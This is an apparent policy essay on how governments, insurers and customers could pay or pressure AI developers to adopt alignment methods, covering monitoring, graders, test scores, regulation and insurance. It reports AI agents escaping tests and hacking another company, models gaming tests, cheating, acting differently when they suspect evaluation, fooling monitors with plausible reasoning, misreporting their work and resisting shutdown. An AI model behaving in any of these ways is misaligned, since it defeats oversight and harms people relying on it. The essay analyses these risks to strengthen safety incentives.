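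This is good evidence that training can reduce failures we can already measure. Anthropic acknowledges that other failures may be too rare or too new to have a test, and that it did not check whether the gains survive extensive RL on other tasks. An outsider can easily verify the results by running public tests on the finished model, but a payer who relied on those tests would be paying for test results.

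Another method is monitoring. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a monitor as an automated system that reads this text, along with other information, and flags suspicious behaviour for blocking or review. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

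The evidence on whether reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor is mixed. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes tests in which reading the reasoning exposed problems that a monitor of actions alone had missed. It also describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which one OpenAI model checked another for security violations. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Nobody has explained the difference, and OpenAI did not publish the number of cases. A plausible written excuse may have persuaded the monitor.

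A payer could use a developer's logs to check how much activity a monitor covered, but could not easily tell what the monitor had missed. Some ways of paying for monitoring would repeat the mistake of the four-hour antibiotic rule. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If a payer rewarded the share of alerts settled within 30 minutes, the quickest way to score well would be to label the alerts false.

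Developers also check training tasks for flaws before using them. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview reports that these checks found numerous flaws, including possible openings for reward hacking, but did not catch every bad task in time. Anthropic has not measured how effective the checks are. A payment for each task checked would therefore reward the checking rather than its results, like the QOF's payments for recording that a doctor gave advice on smoking.

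The most important outcome is that models do no serious harm, but this is a poor basis for payment. Serious incidents are rare, so a year without one is weak evidence of safety, and a developer that looks less carefully will find fewer. Paying for a clean record would also penalise developers that disclose their failures, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

### A contract for keeping reasoning away from graders

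If a grader sees a model's chain of thought and penalizes written plans to cheat, training may remove the plans but not the cheating. Developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from graders. This practice is a better candidate for payment than most because developers determine whether the grader receives the reasoning when they set up the training run, and the software's records should show what they chose.

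Suppose a government paid for this practice by the QOF's rule, with 10 points and thresholds of 40% and 90%. A developer that followed the practice in 28 of its 40 training runs in a year would score 70% and earn 6 points. The table shows some ways it could earn more.

| What the developer does | Runs that count | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports all 40 runs | 28 of 40 | 70% | 6 |
| Follows the practice in 4 more runs | 32 of 40 | 80% | 8 |
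| Declares 5 of the other runs out of scope | 28 of 35 | 80% | 8 |
| Declares 9 of the other runs out of scope | 28 of 31 | 90.3% | 10 |
| Adds 20 small runs that follow the practice | 48 of 60 | 80% | 8 |

Some exclusions would be proper, such as runs in which the model writes no reasoning and so has none to hide. But the payer would have to define a training run much more carefully than the NHS defines a patient with diabetes, because developers can split, merge or add runs, and general practices cannot do that with patients. Counting runs also gives a brief experiment the same weight as the training of a flagship model. If the payer weighted runs by computing power and the 12 non-compliant runs used 70% of the total, the developer would score 30% and earn nothing.

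The payer would also need to define "following the practice". Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that, while Anthropic was training Mythos Preview, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, the part of the training system that scores the model. If the payer counted individual chains of thought, Anthropic would score about 92% and earn all 10 points. If it counted training runs and required complete compliance, the Mythos run would fail. The second rule seems better, because a doctor may have good reasons to leave 10% of patients untreated, but there is no obvious reason to expose 8% of a model's chains of thought to the reward function.

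The same error affected two other Claude models and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a smaller amount of reasoning in one of them. An honest developer could therefore unknowingly make a false claim for the payment, so the payer could not rely on a signed declaration.

An auditor could choose runs at random and inspect what the grader received. Suppose the developer follows the practice in 28 runs but claims 36, enough for all 10 points. An auditor who inspects 5 of the 36 at random has a 74% chance of finding at least one false claim. The audit works only if the records are complete and the developer cannot alter them.

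Some of the necessary arrangements are already under discussion. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any RL run on a frontier model. According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines call for tamper-proof records of RL training and enough access for auditors to check the safety argument. They also make safety part of the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for a run, which is a small form of pay-for-performance inside the company.

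Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that outsiders need lasting, deep access to verify what developers claim. Apollo tests AI models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. One claim Apollo wants developers to support is that training did not reward attempts to subvert them. The contract above covers a tiny part of that claim, and a developer could earn all 10 points while training the model on tasks that encourage deception.

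### Why paying for test results is riskier

Instead of inspecting training runs, a payer could test the finished model and pay for a good score. This resembles paying a doctor for controlling blood pressure instead of for measuring it, but a test score is a much weaker guide to what the payer wants than blood pressure is.

Developers can train towards a known test, much as eClinicalWorks built its software around the certification script. Anthropic's study shows how quickly a developer could do this honestly. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions and found one that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. That solution needed just over 2,000 training examples. If a public score determined a large payment, every developer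 could afford a search like this.

The winning method may be a real improvement, but its score will probably be too high. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and each test score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 5 points too high by chance. Anthropic guarded against this by using tests that Claude had not seen. It also had another model read about 1,600 transcripts of the automated researchers' work, and that model found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. Anthropic had recently learned that Claude could cheat by obtaining test answers or reporting only favourable results. A payer would need similar checks on both the people and the software.

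A model can also pass a test for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that rewarded software for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The software learned to run to the right, whether or not the coin was there. Similarly, a model that behaves well in tests may have learned to behave well only in tests.

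Many models now recognise when they are being tested. Exame reports a November 2026 study in which OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they might be under evaluation. Across the models, the rate was 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, and 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's tools for examining a model's internal workings indicated that Mythos Preview also suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing so.

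A model's ability to recognise tests matters for payment only if the model behaves differently when it suspects one. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and 10% when it does not, and it suspects a test in 80% of tests and 10% of real use. The measured rate of misbehaviour will be 2.8%, while the rate in real use will be 9.1%. If the developer trains the model to recognise every test, the measured rate falls to 1% and the payment rises, but users see no improvement.

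Honest testing can miss serious problems even when no payment is involved. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve without leaving the permitted area, but the next failure may be one that no existing test covers.

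Paying for scores could also discourage developers from testing thoroughly. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and more often exceeded its assigned task. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives this as an example of holding back a model to meet safety standards. The tests were useful because OpenAI had a reason to look for problems. If payment depended on the results, the company would have an incentive to choose easier tests.

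### A model of safety spending under competition

Competition between developers can undo the effect of even a well-chosen payment. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines this with a formal model. The model starts from the safety tax, the extra cost of deploying an aligned system instead of an equally capable unaligned one. OpenAI's 20% for monitoring is one real example.

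In the model, each developer buys computing power ("compute") at a price *r* and divides it between performance and safety:

performance: *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

safety: *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α ÷ *p*^θ

Here *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the compute spent on performance and safety, *A* and *B* are how productive the developer is at each, and α and β are how fast each improves with more compute. The most important quantity is θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. If θ is zero, capability makes no difference to safety.

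A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. Its safety level *s* is the odds that it causes no disaster, so *s* = 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if no disaster happens. If one does, every developer suffers a loss. Each developer chooses its spending to get the best expected result, given what the others choose.

Suppose that α and β are both one-half, θ is 2, and two identical developers each have *s* = 4. Compute then becomes so cheap that both use four times as much for each purpose, which doubles their performance. The extra safety compute alone would double *s*, but doubled performance divides it by four, so *s* falls to 2. The chance that a given developer causes no disaster drops from 80% to 67%, and the chance that neither causes one drops from 64% to 44%. If θ were one-half instead, *s* would rise to about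 5.7 and each developer's chance of causing no disaster to 85%.

Real developers would also change how they split their compute, but Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition still determines the result. If the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes the world safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. When it is, a general subsidy for compute increases the risk.

Subsidising one developer is harder to judge. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the most careful developer, meaning the one that believes safety is hardest to achieve, works if its rivals think safety is very easy and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. But if the subsidised developer is only somewhat more careful, the subsidy can make things worse, because rivals that fall behind cut spending on safety to catch up, and the careful developer may be unable to offset the added risk.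 When they instead define a careful developer as one that expects a disaster to cost it more, subsidising the less careful one is better in many cases, because the subsidy reduces the pressure on that developer to cut corners.

In the model, a very large subsidy to one developer always brings the chance of disaster close to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. This result depends on the prize staying fixed, so that the leader gains nothing from going faster once it is sure to win. The subsidy would also give that developer a near-monopoly on a powerful technology, which many governments would not want.

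These results come from solving the model by computer for many combinations of values, so they are not proofs. The model leaves out staff and data, and covers only one round of decisions. It also assumes that safety improves smoothly with compute, though Jensen and colleagues admit there is much less evidence for this than for performance improving that way. The model's main use is to show that subsidising a safer company and subsidising safety can have different effects.

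A payment tied to a particular safety practice avoids part of the problem because it does not directly make performance cheaper. But a developer that would have followed the practice anyway can spend the payment on performance. Many hospitals similarly took federal money for electronic records they would have bought anyway. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give a developer cheaper compute in return for committing to a level of safety. They also cite earlier modelling by Han and colleagues, in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development could both reduce risk, but only the taxes could also hold back useful innovation.

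### Methods that may not work on the next model

The QOF could base payments on earlier drug trials because patients in 2004 responded to the drugs much as earlier patients had. But AI developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may behave differently. A payment can get more developers to use an existing method, but it cannot show that the method will work on a more capable model.

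Monitoring is the clearest example of a method that may weaken. OpenAI found in earlier work that RL at the scales then in use did not seem to make models much harder to monitor. It also found that a smaller model can match a larger one and be easier to monitor if it reasons for longer, which takes more compute. OpenAI called this extra compute a monitorability tax, and a payer could in principle cover its cost.

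By November 2026 the outlook for chain-of-thought monitoring was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models were better at reasoning without writing anything down, and that RL could increase models' control over what they write. These are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

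Under a contract signed in 2026 to reward monitoring, a payer could therefore still be paying in 2028 for a method that had stopped working, and developers might still score 100%. New York's sepsis rules seem to have had a similar effect on the use of central venous catheters. A payer could reduce this risk by making each indicator expire unless new evidence supports it.

The evidence on alignment training is more encouraging, since Claude's methods worked on larger models and a weaker Claude model improved a stronger one. In Jensen and colleagues' model, θ may be low for failures that are easy to measure and higher for monitoring, although neither finding is an estimate of θ. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* says that the errors the company made while developing Mythos Preview did not pose significant safety risks at that level of capability, but that the same standard of rigour "would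 be insufficient for more capable future models."

### Prizes and research grants

If the main problem is that reliable methods do not exist yet, a payer might do better to fund research than adoption. It could offer a prize to whoever solves a stated problem, or give grants, which pay for research whether or not it succeeds.

The behavior of OpenAI and Anthropic gives this view some support. Both monitor their models and train them against known failures without anyone paying them to. They have commercial reasons to do so, because a model that misleads its users is a bad product. Useful methods also seem to spread through publication. When Claude worked on sycophancy, 98% of its proposals used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. But this evidence covers only two companies, and Anthropic's repeated errors with graders show that even a developer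 that wants to follow a practice may not do so reliably. Unlike a research prize, a payment with audits might help developers follow a practice more reliably.

Prizes work best when anyone can recognise the solution. A prize could be simple to run for failures that public tests already measure. The judges could use a new secret test each year instead of reusing a published one, and hold back half the money until the method had worked on the next generation of models. But automated researchers may soon solve these problems cheaply, and the prize would then add little to what developers could do themselves.

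The harder problems have no clear criterion for success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes important tasks that are hard to supervise because it is unclear what a right answer looks like. The main risk it describes is that AI systems will produce convincing research containing errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. A prize jury could also miss such errors, and announcing a winner might then give developers false confidence in a method that does not work.

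Grants avoid this problem because the payer does not have to declare anything solved. They can also pay for work that makes the other incentives possible, such as building tests for failures that do not yet have one, repeating companies' studies independently, and finding out why the AISI monitor did worse when it could read the reasoning. However, researchers get the money even if they find nothing, and a payer who cannot judge results will also struggle to judge proposals.

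Outside researchers also have less access to models. Anthropic's experiment on Opus 4.8 needed an early version of the model that nobody outside the company could have obtained. But its work on deception used Gemma-2-2B, a small model that anyone can download, and Anthropic has released the software that ran its automated researchers. Grant holders could therefore repeat much of the study on small models, but they would need a developer's cooperation to test whether the methods work on the most capable ones.

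## Fines, audits, insurance and contracts that bear on AI developers

Prizes and grants would add money for alignment research, but the outside pressure that frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) already face comes mostly from threats, such as fines, lawsuits, uninsured losses and lost customers. Several of these threats are only months old and others exist only as bills, so nobody has measured their effects the way researchers measured the QOF's. Their design is easier to judge, including whether a developer could protect itself by using an alignment method or only by producing documents.

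### European duties and fines

The European Union's AI Act covers companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2025 these companies have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). None of this affects how a model behaves. Article 55 also requires makers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", to test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. This comes closer to rewarding alignment methods, but the Act lets each developer choose its own methods.

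The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Medicare also caps its readmission penalties at 3%, but calculates them by formula, so a hospital can work out what each extra readmission will cost. The Commission decides fines case by case, so a developer cannot tell how much it would save by, say, doubling its monitoring.

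The Commission's AI Office checks compliance. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for the makers of the most capable models. It has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. The whistleblower tool could be the more useful of the two, since an outsider with inside knowledge brought the case against eClinicalWorks.

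The first hard case concerns the AI agents that broke out of tests in summer 2026 and hacked other organisations. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that in October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Some lawyers dispute that the Act applies to models still in testing, as *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports. A Commission official told reporters that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

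Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The outcome matters for alignment because developers apply most alignment methods, and make most of their mistakes in applying them, before a model reaches the market.

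One narrower European rule does reward alignment methods. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a company with a general-purpose tool breaks the ban if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes, and the company lacks adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this. The law's explanatory text lists safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its outputs. The maximum fine is 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher.

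This rule avoids some of the problems with a fixed indicator, because the safeguards must reflect the state of the art and the standard should therefore rise as methods improve. An inspector can also check the safeguards by trying to produce the banned images. But the rule does not penalise a tool for refusing harmless requests, so a cautious company may block anything close to the line, much as the four-hour rule encouraged doctors to give antibiotics to anyone who might have pneumonia. Few alignment failures are as easy to define as a banned image, so the approach is hard to extend to deception or reward hacking.

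### The maximum fine and the cost of a delay

A developer with $65 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $1.95 billion for breaking the general-purpose rules. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. But the cap depends on the previous financial year's revenue, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports only $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the company's 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion and its cap in 2027 about $1.5 billion.

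Revenue of $65 billion a year is $178 million a day, so the maximum fine equals about 11 days of revenue. If a safeguard delays a new model that would have raised revenue by 10%, the developer loses $17.8 million in sales a day, and after 110 days the lost sales equal the maximum fine.

A developer also has to consider how likely the fine is. If it sees a 10% chance of the maximum, its expected loss is $195 million, which equals the sales it would lose in an 11-day delay. If half of those sales would have gone on computing and other costs, the equivalent delay is 22 days. A developer that cared only about money, and feared only this fine, would skip any safeguard that caused a longer delay. Real developers have other reasons to be careful, but the fine adds little to them unless the Commission is fairly likely to catch a breach.

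Losing access to the market can cost much more. The US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. For the developer in the example, three weeks without models that bring in half of its revenue would cost up to $1.9 billion, about as much as the maximum fine. The loss would be smaller if customers switched to the developer's older models. The Commission's power to restrict a model may therefore worry developers more than its power to fine them, but regulators may hesitate to use it because a restriction also hurts every business that relies on the model.

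### State laws and federal bills in the United States

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Several states have passed their own laws, and members of Congress have proposed many bills. The table compares some of them.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | What sets off a penalty | Largest sanction | Who checks |
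|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No published safety framework, an unreported incident, or a broken framework | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California | $1 million, then $3 million | State officials |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; registration of auditors from 2029 | Auditing without registration | No penalty for developers that skip an audit | Registered private auditors |
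| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Imminent catastrophic risk | Order suspending the model | Independent auditors and the Commerce Department |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | No ability to shut a system down, or defying an order to do so | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defiance | Homeland Security Department |
| Senate duty of care | Draft, text unpublished | A model judged unsafe | Block on release | Still in dispute |

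According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework, report certain critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. The maximum penalty for one violation is about what the developer with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in every eight minutes. A developer also breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, so the law can hold it to an alignment method it has promised to use. But this gives developers a reason to promise less, or to promise it vaguely. New York also let hospitals write their own sepsis protocols, but it published their death rates. SB 53 has no comparable measure of results beyond the incidents developers report.

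California added rules for AI auditors in September 2026. The laws do not require developers to have an audit, but having one can help a developer reduce its legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. From January 2029, anyone who sells a covered audit will have to register with the state and keep the reports for at least ten years. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They also may not take on an audit if they have a financial interest that would impair their judgement.

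A covered audit examines the controls a developer needs to comply with state law. Since SB 53 mostly requires plans and reports, such an audit would mainly check whether a developer follows its plan, not whether the plan makes its models safer. Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up parts of them by about a year and raised the possibility of placing auditors inside frontier companies. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes a new law that already requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots.

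Congress might override these state laws. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November one of its two sponsors proposed allowing stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but the new text has not appeared. The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

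*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the Senate proposal, which would give developers a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. If the government blocked a model, the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary could also ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps. Such a duty could encourage the use of alignment methods without naming them. Once most developers monitor their agents, a company that does not will struggle to argue that it took reasonable steps. But the standard would do little to spread a method that nobody uses yet.

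The AI Kill Switch Act shows how hard it is to set a penalty. A developer that defied a shutdown order would pay $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That is about a ninth of the daily revenue of a developer that takes in $65 billion a year. If the system brought in more than the fine, paying would be cheaper than obeying. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill apparently would not cover that breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced the bill.

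Anthropic has circulated its own bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would make developers test their models, publish safety plans and accept regular reviews by outside evaluators, who would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if a judge approved and the model threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that developers might pay the evaluators' salaries. Laboratories that certified medical software had strict test scripts and still approved eClinicalWorks twice, so the evaluators' methods would matter as much as who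 paid them.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and both parties support some rules for frontier models. But Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because a Republican president would have to sign it.

### Liability and insurance

People harmed by an AI system can already sue its developer, and damages, unlike fines, grow with the harm. Two of the bills that Crowell & Moring lists, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims of hacking sue the developers and operators of AI agents. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier to claim damages from developers in general (Grande 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Social media companies escaped most such claims because federal law protected them from liability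 for what users posted. AI companies may not have that protection because their models help write the content.

Liability gives developers a reason to buy insurance, and an insurer can charge safer companies lower premiums or refuse to cover companies that lack certain safeguards. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, support this with historical examples. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurer in Philadelphia that encouraged owners to build in brick. Later, insurers funded a laboratory to certify electrical products, and in 1959 they set up an institute that rated cars for crash safety. An insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, so it has a reason to measure risks carefully, and it can change its terms faster than a legislature can change a law.

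Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops standards and audits for AI insurers, and Trout is a consultant to it, so all three have an interest in the argument. Their examples include fires and car crashes, which happen often enough for an insurer to count them and see whether brick or airbags help, but frontier AI lacks such frequent losses. Trout and colleagues accept that the industry does not yet have good risk models for frontier systems, and that insurers cannot reward good behaviour without them.

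The amount of cover also limits the discount an insurer can offer for safety measures. Suppose a developer runs AI agents that use $100 million of computing a year, and that monitoring them adds $20 million but cuts the yearly chance of a large claim from 2% to 1%. With $50 million of cover, the insurer's expected payout falls by $500,000, so even if the insurer passed on the whole saving, the developer would recover only a fortieth of the cost of monitoring. The saving would match the cost only if the developer had $2 billion of cover.

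Insurers that specialise in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, though they profit from such fears. Cover on that scale does not exist, according to an insurance executive in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, reprinted from the *Wall Street Journal*. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million.

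Most ordinary business insurance policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI risks. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks insurers now cover are "silent" in this way. An insurer that has not priced a risk cannot reward anyone for reducing it. In 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, and it is considering others for AI agents. The insurers AIG and Chubb can now use the generative AI exclusions.

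Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a step backwards and would cause more disputes. Marsh represents the companies that buy cover, but it may be right about the short term. Exclusions could still improve incentives later, because a company that wanted cover for AI would have to buy it separately and show an insurer its safeguards. According to the National Law Review, insurance against hacking developed this way, with general policies that could cover hacking without mentioning it, then exclusions, and finally policies written specifically for it.

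Anthropic told investors in its share-offering documents that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that it might not get any cover for some AI liabilities. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes other warnings in the filing about models that resist being shut down or blackmail people.

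An insurer cannot estimate the yearly chance of an event that has never happened, and simulated tests are a poor substitute if models behave differently when they recognise a test. A developer also has little reason to buy cover worth more than its assets. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. If its models caused $1 trillion of damage, the company could lose everything and still leave most of the damage uncompensated. Neither lawsuits nor premiums would make it take that uncompensated damage into account.

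Insurance seems more promising for frequent, moderate harms, such as a customer-service agent that leaks personal data. Insurers would soon collect enough claims to see which safeguards worked. Some people in the industry want the government to pay for losses above a certain level. That might make cover easier to find, but it would weaken the incentive to be careful unless the government attached conditions.

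### Large customers

A large customer can demand safeguards without waiting for a law. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers of its AI assistants from copyright claims, and within months OpenAI, Adobe and others offered similar terms. Trout and colleagues think these promises spread because they were a credible sign of quality. The researchers also report that smaller companies now buy insurance to win contracts with large businesses, and that insurers require them to adopt safeguards before covering them.

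Those customers wanted protection against harm to themselves, whereas Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer after limiting how its model could be used. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon. The direct loss was small, because the defence contract was worth up to $200 million, about one day of Anthropic's revenue by the third quarter. But *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the Pentagon among the risks that the company disclosed to investors.

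The restrictions limited what a customer could do with the model and were not alignment methods, so the ban is only indirect evidence. But it shows that a government can use its purchasing power against a safety restriction as well as for one. Buyers who would not suffer from a failure have little reason to pay to prevent it. Hospitals likewise had little reason to pay for electronic records, and the government paid them to use the records.

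### Promises and public scores

Most of the safety promises developers have made are voluntary. Sixteen companies, fifteen in 2023 and Apple in 2024, made eight commitments to the White House, including on outside testing and the security of their models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was little more than half. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

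These scores measure recorded quality, as the QOF's did. One company might protect its weights well and sensibly keep its methods secret, while another might publish a good policy that its staff ignore. Such scores probably encourage disclosure more than they encourage the practices disclosed.

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord can't be enforced in court, but David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that insurance could push companies to comply. If a company's staff reported a safety problem internally under the accord and its leaders did not deal with it, an insurer might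 in some cases refuse to cover those leaders if they were sued personally.

That threat might make executives take reports seriously, but it could also lead them to discourage staff from writing any. Training errors like those Anthropic made with Claude's reasoning come to light only if somebody looks for them and records what they find.

Developers can also withdraw a promise when it becomes expensive. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed the pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Mowshowitz reads the company's share-offering documents as saying that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry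 does. Anthropic also warned investors that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

This is the situation in Jensen and colleagues' model, where a careful developer that falls behind can leave the world no safer. Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge is therefore not absurd, though it is convenient for the company. Outsiders can place little reliance on a promise that the company keeps only while it is ahead.

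### Training runs and releases stopped without a fine

Developers have nevertheless stopped work at their own expense. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

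No regulator had fined OpenAI or Anthropic. In the earlier example, delaying a release by two weeks costs a developer about $250 million in sales, more than the $195 million it would expect to lose from a 10% chance of the maximum European fine. So the fine alone would hardly have justified the kind of costs the two companies accepted.

OpenAI and Anthropic were still under outside pressure. The attacks had made headlines, members of Congress were drafting bills in response, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. After a second serious incident, they could have lost customers, investors or permission to release their models. These pauses also came after something had visibly gone wrong, in the outside world or in the company's own tests, so they are weak evidence about how a developer behaves when a method is missing but nothing has failed yet. Each company decided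 for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume.
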